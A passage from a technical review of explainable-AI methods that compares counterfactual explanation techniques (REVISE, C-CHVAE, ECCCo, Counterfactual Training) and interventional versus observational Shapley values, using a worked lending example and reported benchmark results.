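Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give a better argument for ignoring off-manifold behaviour. A model can match the truth perfectly on all training and test data and still depart from it elsewhere, because the data don't determine what the model should do there. They conclude that a model should be characterised mainly by its behaviour on the manifold. The three lending rules fit this description. Nothing in the lender's data favours A over C, so a score of 10 at (50, 8) is no evidence of how past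 applicants' incomes and savings relate to repayment.

I think this is right about what the model learned from the data, but the lender still has to use one rule. If it uses rule C, it will reject a real person at (50, 8), even though nothing in the data supports the rejection. The lack of data there is a reason to check what the model does, since no accuracy test on past applicants would have caught the problem.

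The objection is much stronger for inputs that could never reach the model. The lender's response to the impossible (40, 45), for example, matters only if someone mistypes a form. This suggests restricting the search to inputs that could plausibly arise in use, including rare ones. Taufiq and colleagues' feature attribution method allows something similar, since it can restrict the model's inputs to the data manifold or to any other region of interest. The lender's region would include (50, 8) and exclude (40, 45), which a density estimate alone can't do.

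A manifold constraint does not keep out every quirk of a model. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that image classifiers also have quirks along the manifold. However, developers can deliberately shape a model's off-manifold behaviour to mislead explanations that rely on it.

A lender that finds rule C's behaviour unacceptable can also change the model. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) penalises a model during training for sensitivity to changes that lead off an estimated manifold. Rules A, B and C respond identically to movement along the line and differ only in their response to movement away from it. Removing the second kind of response entirely would produce the rule

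(25 × income + 5 × savings) / 26

This rule also gives every past applicant a score equal to their income. But with straight-line distance and no constraint on the search, its closest counterfactual for the applicant at (40, 8) is (50, 10). A raise to 50 without extra savings now increases the score to about 49.6 instead of cutting it to 10. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) pursues a related aim by generating counterfactuals during training. It judges a model by how plausible and actionable its counterfactuals are, counting only valid ones that reflect what the model has learned.

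## Does a plausible counterfactual show what the model learned, or what the generator learned?

A manifold constraint requires an estimate of what real cases look like, and many methods get that estimate from a surrogate generator. A counterfactual may then look realistic because of what the generator learned, and reveal little about the classifier that made the decision. Altmeyer and colleagues object that this shifts the task of learning what a realistic case is to the surrogate, so the explanation no longer depends on the classifier alone.

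The surrogate method they test is REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new cases. The search starts from the person's compressed representation, z, and expands it into a full case. It then adds the classifier's loss for the desired decision to a penalty for distance from the original, and moves z in the direction that reduces the total. These steps repeat until the total stops falling. The autoencoder generates every candidate, although the classifier affects the direction of each step.

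Altmeyer and colleagues used three methods to turn a handwritten nine into a "seven" for a small network with more than 90% test accuracy and no special training to resist adversarial examples. REVISE produced the most convincing seven. The image from the search of Wachter and colleagues still looked like a nine, and the image from a method by Schut and colleagues, which searches for inputs the classifier is confident about, resembled an adversarial example. Someone who saw only the REVISE image might conclude that the network had learned what a seven looks like. But the network also classified the other two images as sevens, and REVISE uses an autoencoder that had learned the shapes of digits separately.

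### Two uses of "faithful"

The generator has an even larger role in C-CHVAE, the autoencoder method of Pawelczyk and colleagues. It tries random changes to the person's compressed representation, small ones first, and returns the smallest change it finds that alters the decision. The classifier is used only to check whether each candidate changes the decision, and the autoencoder determines the candidates and the distances between them.

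In an experiment on artificial data, the points formed three clusters, and the classifier approved any point whose second coordinate, x₂, was above 6. For points in one of the clusters, methods that look for small changes raised only x₂, which put the counterfactuals in a corner with no data. C-CHVAE mostly returned points in dense regions. Reaching a dense approved region from that cluster also requires changing the first coordinate, x₁, which the classifier ignores.

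Pawelczyk and colleagues call the points in dense regions faithful. Their two tests compare a counterfactual with training cases that the model correctly places in the desired class. The first is whether a chain of short steps connects the counterfactual to such a case, as in the work of Laugel and colleagues. The second divides the counterfactual's distance to the nearest such case by that case's distance to its own nearest neighbour. Suppose the lender has approved applicants at (50, 10), (51, 10.2) and so on up the line. Then (50, 8) is 2 from its nearest approved case, which is 1.02 from the next one, so the ratio is about 1.96, compared with 0 for (50, 10).

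Altmeyer and colleagues use "faithful" with almost the opposite emphasis, since they judge a counterfactual by what the classifier has learned rather than by what real cases look like. The rest of this section uses the word in their sense.

### How to get a picture of a class out of a classifier

Formally, a counterfactual is plausible if it is drawn from p(x | y⁺), the true distribution of cases in the desired class y⁺. It is faithful if it is drawn from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution implied by the classifier with weights θ.

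An ordinary classifier doesn't output a distribution over inputs. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Altmeyer and colleagues borrow a way of reading the logits from energy-based modelling. The energy E(x | y⁺) of an input is its logit for the desired class with the sign reversed, so an input that scores highly has low energy. The implied distribution makes low-energy inputs more likely:

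p_θ(x | y⁺) ∝ exp(−E(x | y⁺))

To draw samples from this distribution, they start from a random input and repeatedly apply the update

x_{j+1} = x_j − (ε²/2) · ∇E(x_j | y⁺) + ε · r_j

The gradient ∇E gives the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the classifier more likely to assign the input to the desired class. Random noise, r_j, keeps the samples from all settling at the same point, and ε sets the step size. The experiments used 500 steps per sample.

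Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these generated samples. Implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactual to a set of real training cases of the desired class. Lower is better for both metrics. The distance is straight-line distance for tabular data and a measure of structural dissimilarity for images.

Their own method, ECCCo, searches for a counterfactual that minimises

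ℓ(x′, y⁺) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′ | y⁺) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The first two terms penalise missing the desired decision and moving far from the original input, as in the search of Wachter and colleagues. The third penalises high energy, which pushes the counterfactual towards inputs that the classifier scores as typical of the class. The search requires no sampling, because the energy of x′ is computed directly from the classifier.

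The last term, Ω, uses conformal prediction to penalise uncertainty. Conformal prediction measures how low a probability the classifier tends to give the correct label on held-out cases, and uses this to set a cut-off. For a new input, it lists every label whose probability passes the cut-off. An ambiguous input gets a long list, and Ω is a smooth penalty on the list's length. A variant called ECCCo+ restricts the search to the main directions in which the data vary. Because these directions come from the data, ECCCo+ reintroduces a simple surrogate.

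### Results on housing data

On California Housing, a standard dataset of house prices, Altmeyer and colleagues compared a plain ensemble of five networks with an ensemble of five joint energy models. A joint energy model is trained both to classify real inputs and to generate realistic ones. The distances in the table are averages over valid counterfactuals, and the success rate is the share of searches that found a valid one.

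| Method | Plain: unfaithfulness | Plain: implausibility | Plain: success rate | Joint: unfaithfulness | Joint: implausibility | Joint: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 100% | 1.71 | 0.99 | 100% |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 74% | 1.39 | 0.59 | 62% |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 100% | 1.40 | 0.69 | 100% |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 97% | 1.28 | 0.60 | 100% |

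The best evidence for the objection is in the implausibility columns. REVISE scores 0.58 for one ensemble and 0.59 for the other, although only the joint models were trained to generate realistic inputs. Someone judging the ensembles by the realism of their REVISE counterfactuals would see almost no difference. ECCCo shows a clear difference, with implausibility falling from 1.94 to 0.69.

For the plain ensemble, the REVISE counterfactuals are on average 0.58 from real cases and 3.96 from the generated samples. By the triangle inequality, the samples must be at least 3.38 from the real cases on average. The same calculation for the joint ensemble gives a minimum of only 0.80. The plain ensemble was slightly more accurate (88% against 86%), so accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier's implied distribution resembles the data.

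The unfaithfulness results give the objection much less support. If the surrogate pulled explanations away from the classifier, REVISE should be less faithful than unconstrained search, but it is slightly more faithful for the plain ensemble, with an unfaithfulness score of 3.96 against 4.04, and clearly more faithful for the joint one, at 1.39 against 1.71. For the joint ensemble, it also matches ECCCo. One would expect this if the autoencoder and the joint models had learned similar distributions from the same data, so that a realistic case is close to both. However, the REVISE averages leave out the 26% and 38% of searches that failed, and people whose searches failed would get no explanation.

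On the plain ensemble, ECCCo cuts unfaithfulness by only about 9% compared with unconstrained search, and it raises implausibility by about 72%. Nearly all of the reduction in unfaithfulness comes from the energy term. Without that term, unfaithfulness is 4.03, and without the conformal term it is 3.70. ECCCo's counterfactuals also require about four and a half times as much total change as the unconstrained ones, and REVISE's require about five times as much.

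On MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits, the gaps in faithfulness almost vanish. For a plain network, unfaithfulness is 0.243 for ECCCo, 0.247 for unconstrained search and 0.248 for REVISE. For a convolutional network, ECCCo and REVISE both score 0.248, and unconstrained search scores 0.249. Some of these gaps are larger than the variation between runs, so they may not be due to chance. But the three pictures of a seven looked completely different, and the metric, which is meant to distinguish such pictures, gives REVISE and unconstrained search almost the same score.

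### Is the metric about the decision at all?

Someone who asks for an explanation that is true to the model presumably wants to know how the model decides. But the energy metric also depends on something that doesn't affect any decision. Adding the same quantity to every logit changes the energy but not the classifier's probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

For example, suppose the lender's classifier has an approval logit of income − 50 and a rejection logit of 0. It approves if the approval logit is at least as high, which is the familiar income rule. Subtracting (income − 5 × savings)² from both logits gives a new classifier that makes the same decision, with the same probability, for every possible applicant. But the energy for approval rises from 0 to 100 at (50, 8) and stays at 0 at (50, 10). Under the energy-based definition, the two points are equally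 faithful to the old classifier, but (50, 8) is far less faithful than (50, 10) to the new one.

A manifold constraint can give the same result for models that treat unusual applicants differently. The energy metric depends on the absolute level of the logits, so it can give different results for models that make the same decision about every applicant. The metric is easier to defend for joint energy models, whose training sets that level, than for plain classifiers, where the level is largely a by-product of training.

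The sampling also causes problems. With the step size used in the experiments, the update formula requires noise more than a hundred times stronger than Altmeyer and colleagues added. Weak noise is common in energy-based modelling, but it makes the samples move mostly toward inputs with extremely high scores. Under the income rule, a run that starts at (40, 8) gains £1,000 of income at each step and ends near (540, 8) after 500 steps. The counterfactuals (50, 8) and (50, 10) are both about 490 away from there, and an income of 90 would count as more faithful than either. Under rule C, the sampler would raise savings and cut income until income was far below zero. This shows the strange direction of rule C, but it doesn't help the applicant find the threshold.

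Trained networks are more complicated than these linear rules, but Altmeyer and colleagues report a related problem. Without proper regularisation, ECCCo sometimes reduces the energy too far.

Averaging the distances also favours the middle of a class over its edge. If approved applicants are spread evenly along the line from an income of 50 to 100, the point (50, 10), which is on the line, is about 25.5 from them on average. The point (75, 13), which is off the line, averages only about 13. The implausibility metric would therefore rate the off-manifold point as more plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues chose an average because the single nearest case might be an outlier, which is a fair concern, but the average measures centrality as much as realism.

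One of their detailed results is also puzzling. They tried an earlier version of ECCCo that penalised distance to the generated samples instead of energy. Without that penalty, it should be the same search as ECCCo without its energy term. For the plain ensemble on California Housing, the two agree on implausibility, uncertainty, total change, sparsity and success rate, but their unfaithfulness scores are 1.24 and 4.05. That gap is about eight times the gap between ECCCo and unconstrained search, so unfaithfulness scores seem to depend heavily on how the samples were produced or compared. Scores from the same set-up may still be comparable.

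This weakens the claim that a lower score means a truer explanation. For the applicant at (40, 8), the counterfactual (50, 8) describes the income rule exactly, but the metric can't reflect this. The comparison between the two ensembles is unaffected, because it relies on how REVISE and ECCCo respond to a change of model.

### Finding out what the generator added

A more direct way to separate the generator's contribution from the classifier's is to undo parts of the counterfactual and see whether the decision changes back. Take the constrained answer (50, 10) and return savings to 8. Rule A still approves, so the extra savings came from the data rather than the rule. Rules B and C reject, so the savings mattered under those rules. But (50, 8) is off the manifold, so a strict constraint forbids the query this check needs.

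Some image methods reset parts of the counterfactual image to the original pixels. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* includes this step in a method called the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE). The paper argues that an explanation should reveal how a classifier works, so an ugly counterfactual that clearly shows which features the classifier uses is better than a beautiful one that doesn't.

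The paper argues that staying on the manifold is not enough to achieve this, because a search for the smallest change may stop at a small, accidental bump in the classifier's score. For example, a version of the income rule might also approve incomes between 42 and 42.1 by accident. The point (42, 8.4) would then be valid, exactly on the line, and closer to the applicant than (50, 10), but it would give a very misleading idea of how the rule treats income in general.

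SCE tries to avoid such bumps. It first trains a smoother copy of the classifier, then follows the copy's gradient, using a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) to keep the changes realistic. It stops only when the original classifier changes its decision. When it produces another counterfactual for the same image, it blocks the changes it has already used.

To test for accidental flips, the paper retrains the classifier from different starting weights and measures how often counterfactuals that flip the original classifier's prediction also flip the retrained one's. On a task of detecting smiles in photos, two diffusion-based methods, DiME and FastDiME, scored 91% and 78%. When the photos also had a copyright-style tag in the corner that was correlated with smiling, their scores fell to 12.4% and 14.8%. SCE scored 92.6% without the tag and 100% with it. On the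 tagged photos, then, most of the DiME and FastDiME counterfactuals depended on details of one network, even though each method had a generator to keep its counterfactuals on the manifold.

The same paper also has evidence in favour of generators, from an experiment in which the generator made it easier to find a flaw in the classifier. The experiment used artificial images of squares on a background. The classifier should judge the brightness of the square but learns to rely on the background. With the full SCE method, 96.1% of the counterfactuals also flipped the copy, compared with 41.4% without the diffusion model. The researchers then had a simulated user, who knew the right answers, use the counterfactuals to correct the training data. Retraining removed 93.4% of the classifier's errors with the full method and 32.8% without the diffusion model.

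For example, a classifier for blond hair changed its decision when SCE darkened the hair, but also when SCE changed features associated with being male or female. The generator made the face realistic in both cases, so the realism is not evidence about the classifier. But if the decision changes while the hair colour stays the same, the classifier must be responding to something else in the image.

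The test with a second copy probably favours SCE, because SCE searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier. The test also counts a flip that occurs only in the original network as a failure of fidelity, even though the flip correctly describes the network in use. For example, an applicant with an income of 42.05 would get the loan under the rule with the accidental bump. The test measures whether an explanation describes the classifier's general behaviour, which matters to an engineer but may matter less to that applicant.

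### Making the model's own counterfactuals plausible

Altmeyer and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a counterfactual should be only as plausible as the classifier permits. An implausible result is then a reason to improve the classifier. *Counterfactual Training*, by several of the same researchers, proposes a way to do so.

In each round of training, the method picks some training cases, chooses a different class for each, and searches for counterfactuals. It pairs each completed counterfactual x′ with a real case x⁺ from the target class and adds this term to the training loss:

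E(x⁺ | y⁺) − E(x′ | y⁺)

Minimising it lowers the energy of the real case and raises the energy of the counterfactual, so the classifier learns to treat real cases as more typical of the class. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two effects increasingly cancel out. The method also includes a form of adversarial training, in which it saves barely changed inputs from early in each search and trains the classifier to keep giving them their original label.

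Rule C has weights of −3 on income and 20 on savings, and its closest counterfactual for the applicant is (40, 8.5). If the real approved case is (60, 12), the extra term moves the weights in the direction of the difference between the two points, (20, 3.5). The weight on income therefore rises much faster than the weight on savings, and further rounds would turn the penalty on income into a reward.

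The paper compares networks trained this way with conventionally trained ones, mainly using ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals. The table gives results for the five non-synthetic datasets. The first measure of implausibility is an average distance, as before. The second compares the distribution of the counterfactuals with that of real cases, and is zero only if the two match.

| Dataset | Fall in implausibility (distance) | Fall in implausibility (distribution) | Valid counterfactuals, before → after |
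|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 10.7% | 63.1% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | 10.1% | 50.4% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7% | 24.8% | 100% → 94% |
| Adult | 0.2% (not significant) | 34.4% | 99% → 68% |
| MNIST | 6.4% | −70.3% (not significant) | 100% → 100% |

Implausibility fell by an average of 15.6% on the distance measure and 25.3% on the distribution measure across all nine datasets, four of which were synthetic. The paper's headline figure of up to 90% comes from synthetic data arranged in circles. The gains on real data are useful but mostly much smaller, and the paper compares its method with a deliberately weak baseline. The new networks were also far more resistant to adversarial attacks, and their ordinary accuracy barely changed except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

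The method can also protect features that people can't change, such as age, by leaving them out of the comparison with real cases. With the protected features held fixed, the change needed for a valid counterfactual fell by 18.5% on average across the nine datasets. On Give Me Some Credit it fell by 66%, but on the credit card data it rose by 18%. The networks' sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero on the credit card data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit.

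When the researchers used REVISE instead of ECCCo to produce counterfactuals during training, plausibility usually improved less and was more likely to get worse. They had expected this because REVISE's counterfactuals depend so much on its surrogate generator. If a generator always returns realistic cases, its counterfactuals don't expose the classifier's mistakes, so there is less for training to correct. This result is better evidence for the objection than the unfaithfulness scores because it doesn't rely on distances to generated samples.

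Changing the model disadvantages some of the people it is used to assess. The drop in valid counterfactuals on Adult and the credit card data means that the search found no answer for more people, although the paper notes that longer searches can recover some of them. The paper also acknowledges that people may need to make larger changes on average when training removes implausible counterfactuals that required only small ones. Under rule C, the applicant could have got the loan by saving another £500, but a retrained model would probably close off that route. If someone has already been rejected under rule C, a plausible counterfactual from the retrained model doesn't explain that rejection.

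## What is the dispute in feature attribution about being true to the model or true to the data?

Researchers also disagree about whether feature attribution methods should query models on unrealistic inputs. For example, an attribution might show that the rejected applicant's income took 20 points off their score and that their savings made no difference. Many methods calculate these contributions as Shapley values, which requires a rule for what the model would have predicted if some of the features were unknown. One of the two usual rules involves querying the model on inputs off the manifold.

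### Two ways to leave out a feature

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to share a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets the amount by which the earnings rise when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible joining orders. In a team of n, member i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

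The sum runs over every group S that excludes i, and v(S) is what that group would earn alone. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In feature attribution, the members are features and the earnings are the model's score. The difficulty is defining v(S), because a model that takes income and savings can't score income alone. Write x_S for the person's known values and X_R for the remaining features, which vary from person to person. The two usual definitions are

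- interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- observational: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here E is an average. The interventional version fills in the missing features from the whole population, whatever the known values are. The observational version fills them in only from people who share the known values. The names come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). Other papers call the two versions marginal and conditional, or off-manifold and on-manifold. If all the features are independent, the two versions are identical.

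For example, suppose the incomes of the lender's past applicants are spread evenly from 20 to 100. Average income is then 60, average savings are 12, and the average score is 60 under all three lending rules. The applicant at (40, 8) scores 40, so the Shapley values must add up to −20.

Rule A scores income alone. Under the interventional definition, knowing that the applicant saves 8 leaves the expected score at 60, because the unknown income is still averaged over the whole population. Savings therefore get 0, and income gets all of the −20. Under the observational definition, knowing the savings first lowers the expected score to 40, because everyone who saves 8 earns 40, and then knowing the income adds nothing. If income is known first, it accounts for the whole drop. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature −10.

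| Rule | Interventional: income | Interventional: savings | Observational: income | Observational: savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: income | −20 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B: 5 × savings | 0 | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| C: 20 × savings − 3 × income | +60 | −80 | −10 | −10 |

The interventional values describe each rule correctly. Under rule C, for instance, the applicant's low income helped them. The observational values are the same for all three rules, because the rules agree on every past applicant.

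### The case for interventional values

The observational values for rule A assign half of the shortfall to savings, although the rule never uses savings. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) object to results like this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They call a feature a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Their Dummy axiom requires every dummy to get zero attribution. Interventional values satisfy this axiom, but observational values can violate it.

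The violation also occurs in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten available features, but observational values also credited the other seven.

This is surprising because people often justify Shapley values by a theorem that they are the only values that satisfy a short list of axioms, including a version of Dummy. But the theorem is about v, the function that gives the earnings of each group. Under the observational definition, v depends on the data as well as the model, so savings can affect v even if the model ignores them. The theorem holds under either definition, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

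Sundararajan and Najmi also show that observational values are fragile when computed directly from the training data. If nobody else in the data has the applicant's exact income or exact savings, fixing either feature leaves only the applicant. Whichever feature is fixed first gets all the credit, so on average every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does. In the diabetes data, a tiny amount of added noise would cause this. Averaging over similar patients helps, but the results then depend on how similar the patients have to be. This is an estimation problem, though, and better estimates would not make observational values satisfy the Dummy axiom.

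Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for the interventional definition. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the world, income and savings may affect each other or share a cause. Inside the computer, changing the number in the income field doesn't change the number in the savings field. To find out what the income field does, one should therefore set it to 40 and let the other field vary as it does in the population. In the notation of causal inference, where do(X_S = x_S) means setting features rather than observing them,

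E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The argument doesn't require knowing how income affects savings, because its only causal claim is that a model's inputs determine its output.

Lundberg and Lee popularised Shapley values in machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP. They defined their values observationally but computed interventional ones as an easier approximation, which other researchers then tried to improve. Partly in response to this history, Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was already the right quantity, and that these improvements would make the explanations worse.

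The argument for interventional values is convincing if the question is how a piece of software responds to its inputs, but it doesn't show that people are asking that question. An applicant may want to know what would happen if their real income rose. The answer then depends on the relation between real income and real savings, which interventional values leave out by design.

### The case for observational values

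Frye and colleagues object that interventional values rely on what a model does with inputs it was never trained to handle, a problem they call "garbage-in-garbage-out". To fill in missing features, the interventional method pastes some of one person's values into other people's records. With handwritten digits, it pastes pixels from one image into another, and the result often doesn't look like a digit. Neural networks can behave erratically on such inputs, so they deny that interventional values are a controlled study of how a model uses its features.

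Rule C has the same problem on a small scale. Its interventional values of +60 and −80 come partly from hypothetical people such as (40, 20), who save half their income and score 280. The values describe the rule correctly, but they are large because of how it scores people the lender has never seen.

To test whether this leads to wrong explanations, Frye and colleagues built an outlier-detection task with a known answer. Each of 10,000 artificial cases had 20 features and a hidden setting of 0 or 1. In 99% of cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the hidden setting. In the other 1%, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite setting, which made the case an outlier. An isolation forest separated the two groups perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values.

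Even at the lowest noise level, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong, and at a noise level of 0.15, two thirds were. The observational error rate was far lower at every noise level. The interventional explanations went wrong because the pasting often combined features from cases with opposite hidden settings, which turned ordinary cases into outliers.

This task is unusually hard for interventional values, because an outlier detector is supposed to react to combinations that real data lack, and pasting creates such combinations. The test also scores explanations on whether they identify why a case is unusual, which is a fact about the data. An interventional explanation that fails the test may still correctly describe how the forest responds to pasted inputs. But someone who asks why the detector flagged a transaction probably wants to know what is odd about it, and interventional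 values were often wrong about that.

Frye and colleagues also trained two neural networks on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people and were equally accurate. The interventional value of sex was zero for one of them, but the observational values were similar for both. A regulator who relied on interventional values might conclude that one network treated men and women alike and the other didn't, even though their decisions were almost the same.

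The zero for sex accurately describes what happens when someone edits that entry and leaves everything else alone, but it is misleading about whether predictions differ between men and women, because a network can infer sex from other features. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the reverse mistake. When a model complies with a rule against using some feature, observational values may still be large for that feature, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model is using it. Both mistakes come from using one kind of value to answer a question that calls for the other, so a fairness audit may well need both kinds.

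A further experiment by Frye and colleagues shows what observational values measure when a model is good. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They then trained a new forest on every subset of the ten features, 1,024 in all, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages matched the original forest's observational values. The mathematical reason is that if a model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones, the observational v(S) becomes p(y | x_S), the true probability of the outcome given the known features. The observational values then depend only on the data and would be the same for any other perfect model. Supporters can reasonably say that such values show which features are informative, but the values can't show how one accurate model differs from another.

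Observational values are also hard to compute in practice, because they require the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, for every possible set of known features. This distribution can't be observed directly, so Frye and colleagues tried two ways of learning it. One trains a generative model of the data. The other, the direct method, trains a second model to predict the output of the model being explained from incomplete inputs. They measured the average squared error between the estimated v(S) and the model's full output. On the drug data, where the best possible score was 0.0436, interventional filling-in scored 0.0634, the generative model 0.0536 and the direct method 0.0441. The generative model closed only about half of the gap between interventional filling-in and the best possible score. The direct method nearly closed it, but needs retraining for each model to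 be explained.

### Tests on loans and genes

Chen and colleagues argue that neither definition is right in general. They begin with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years, trained on health survey data from 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while observational values gave it some because it is correlated with features the model used, and the credit for the other features fell. So observational values can depend on which features the analyst includes, even ones the model never receives. Chen and colleagues think this can help detect when a model may still respond to a sensitive feature through others after the developers have removed it, though they add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find these substitutes.

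In their first application, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then reset up to ten features to the population average in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They conclude that an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model.

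However, the test favours interventional values by design. In a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. Resetting the feature to its average changes the score by exactly this amount, with the opposite sign. Log odds in a logistic regression are linear, so the interventional ranking puts the most effective resets first by definition, and no other ranking could do better. Chen and colleagues point out the connection themselves, although they present the result as an experimental finding.

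The test also resets features one at a time, which ignores the dependence between them. Under rule A, resetting savings takes the applicant from (40, 8) to (40, 12), and the score stays at 40. Observational values look bad because they attribute the low score equally to savings and income. But if the applicant can only save 12 by earning 60, then someone who sets out to save more will end up at (60, 12) and score 60. Moving related features together would narrow the gap between the rankings, but whether the test should do this depends on why the features are related. The LendingClub features also included age, which no applicant can change. So the test shows that interventional values predict how the model responds to edited inputs, but not that real applicants would do better by following them.

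Their second application is a search for genes that affect patients' response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated each patient's response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by average Shapley value. At each position in the list, the observational ranking had included more of the 40 causal genes than the interventional one. When several genes are highly correlated, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and it may drop the causal one. A dropped gene has an interventional value of zero, but it can still rank highly on observational values because they spread credit among correlated genes.

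A biologist can get a similar benefit by changing the model instead of the attribution method. Elastic Net tends to spread weight across correlated genes and was already more popular than Lasso for this kind of work. When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, interventional values recovered more of the causal genes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. Interventional values suit someone who wants to understand a particular model, and observational values suit someone who is using a model to learn about the world. This is persuasive, but the two experiments support it less than they seem to. The loan experiment mostly confirms a formula, and the gene experiment concerns a model that biologists had reason to replace anyway. Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

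### A compromise, and what it gives up

Taufiq and colleagues try to combine the two approaches in a method called ManifoldShap. It fills in missing features as the interventional method does, but throws away any completed input that falls outside a chosen region Z. The value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

Z can be the region where the estimated density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that contains a given share of the data. In practice, one trains a classifier to predict whether an input is in Z, and averages the model's output over the inputs that the classifier places in Z. Changes to the model outside Z then do not affect the explanation.

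Taufiq and colleagues tested this on two artificial features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that used only the first. They then made the function depend on the second feature as well, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. The table shows how often each method ranked the second feature above the first across 500 data points.

| Method | Original function | Function changed off-manifold |
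|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
| Observational | more than 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

The interventional ranking was perfect for the original function but unreliable after a change that affected almost no real cases. ManifoldShap did reasonably well on both functions. A test on data about criminal defendants gave a similar result. The classifier relied only on race for realistic inputs, but on two irrelevant features for unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant feature first. The interventional and observational methods both ranked an irrelevant feature first more often than race. The observational method failed because Taufiq and colleagues had correlated the irrelevant features with race to expose this weakness.

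Because ManifoldShap is a compromise, it still ranked the second feature first for some points (the 4% in the table), even though the original function ignored that feature. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero credit if checking each feature separately is enough to decide whether an input belongs to Z. This condition holds when Z is defined by a rule such as "income between 20 and 100 and savings between 4 and 20", but not when Z follows the line on which savings are a fifth of income.

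The lender's data show how large the effect can be. Let Z contain every point whose savings are within some distance of a fifth of income. For the applicant at (40, 8) under rule A, ManifoldShap gives these values:

| Distance allowed, in savings | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 8 | −15 | −5 |
| 12 | −20 | 0 |

With a narrow band, savings of 8 imply an income between 35 and 45, so savings get as much blame as under the observational definition. The values are interventional if the band is wide enough to include any income in the data. On a thin manifold, the compromise therefore amounts to choosing the observational definition. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses causal accuracy when the manifold is sparse or low-dimensional, and that its results depend on how well Z represents the real manifold.

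They also defend giving credit to an unused feature. If a feature helps decide whether an input is in Z, there is a second model that uses the feature and gives the same output as the first everywhere in Z. They argue that zero credit would be misleading because the two models are indistinguishable there. Someone who cares only about behaviour within Z should accept this argument, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to know which rule the lender is using.

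### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers disagree even about which definition is standard. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), observational values have become the standard in this kind of explanation. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most common software packages compute interventional ones. Both could be true if researchers write about observational values while most users compute interventional ones.

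The labels also cause confusion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Frye and colleagues as supporters of the interventional approach, which they oppose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes their Shapley values as interventional. It recommends that any paper reporting Shapley values name the value function it uses. This would be a modest but useful reform, since the choice of value function can change which feature looks most important.

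Several papers follow Chen and colleagues in choosing the definition to suit the question. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that observational values are the relevant ones when the question is which features carry information about the prediction, and that querying the model on unrealistic inputs is then a real drawback. It provides confidence intervals for these values, which earlier software lacked. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for observational values, is more critical of interventional values, warning that they can be misleading when features are highly dependent, because the model's output for implausible combinations has little practical relevance.

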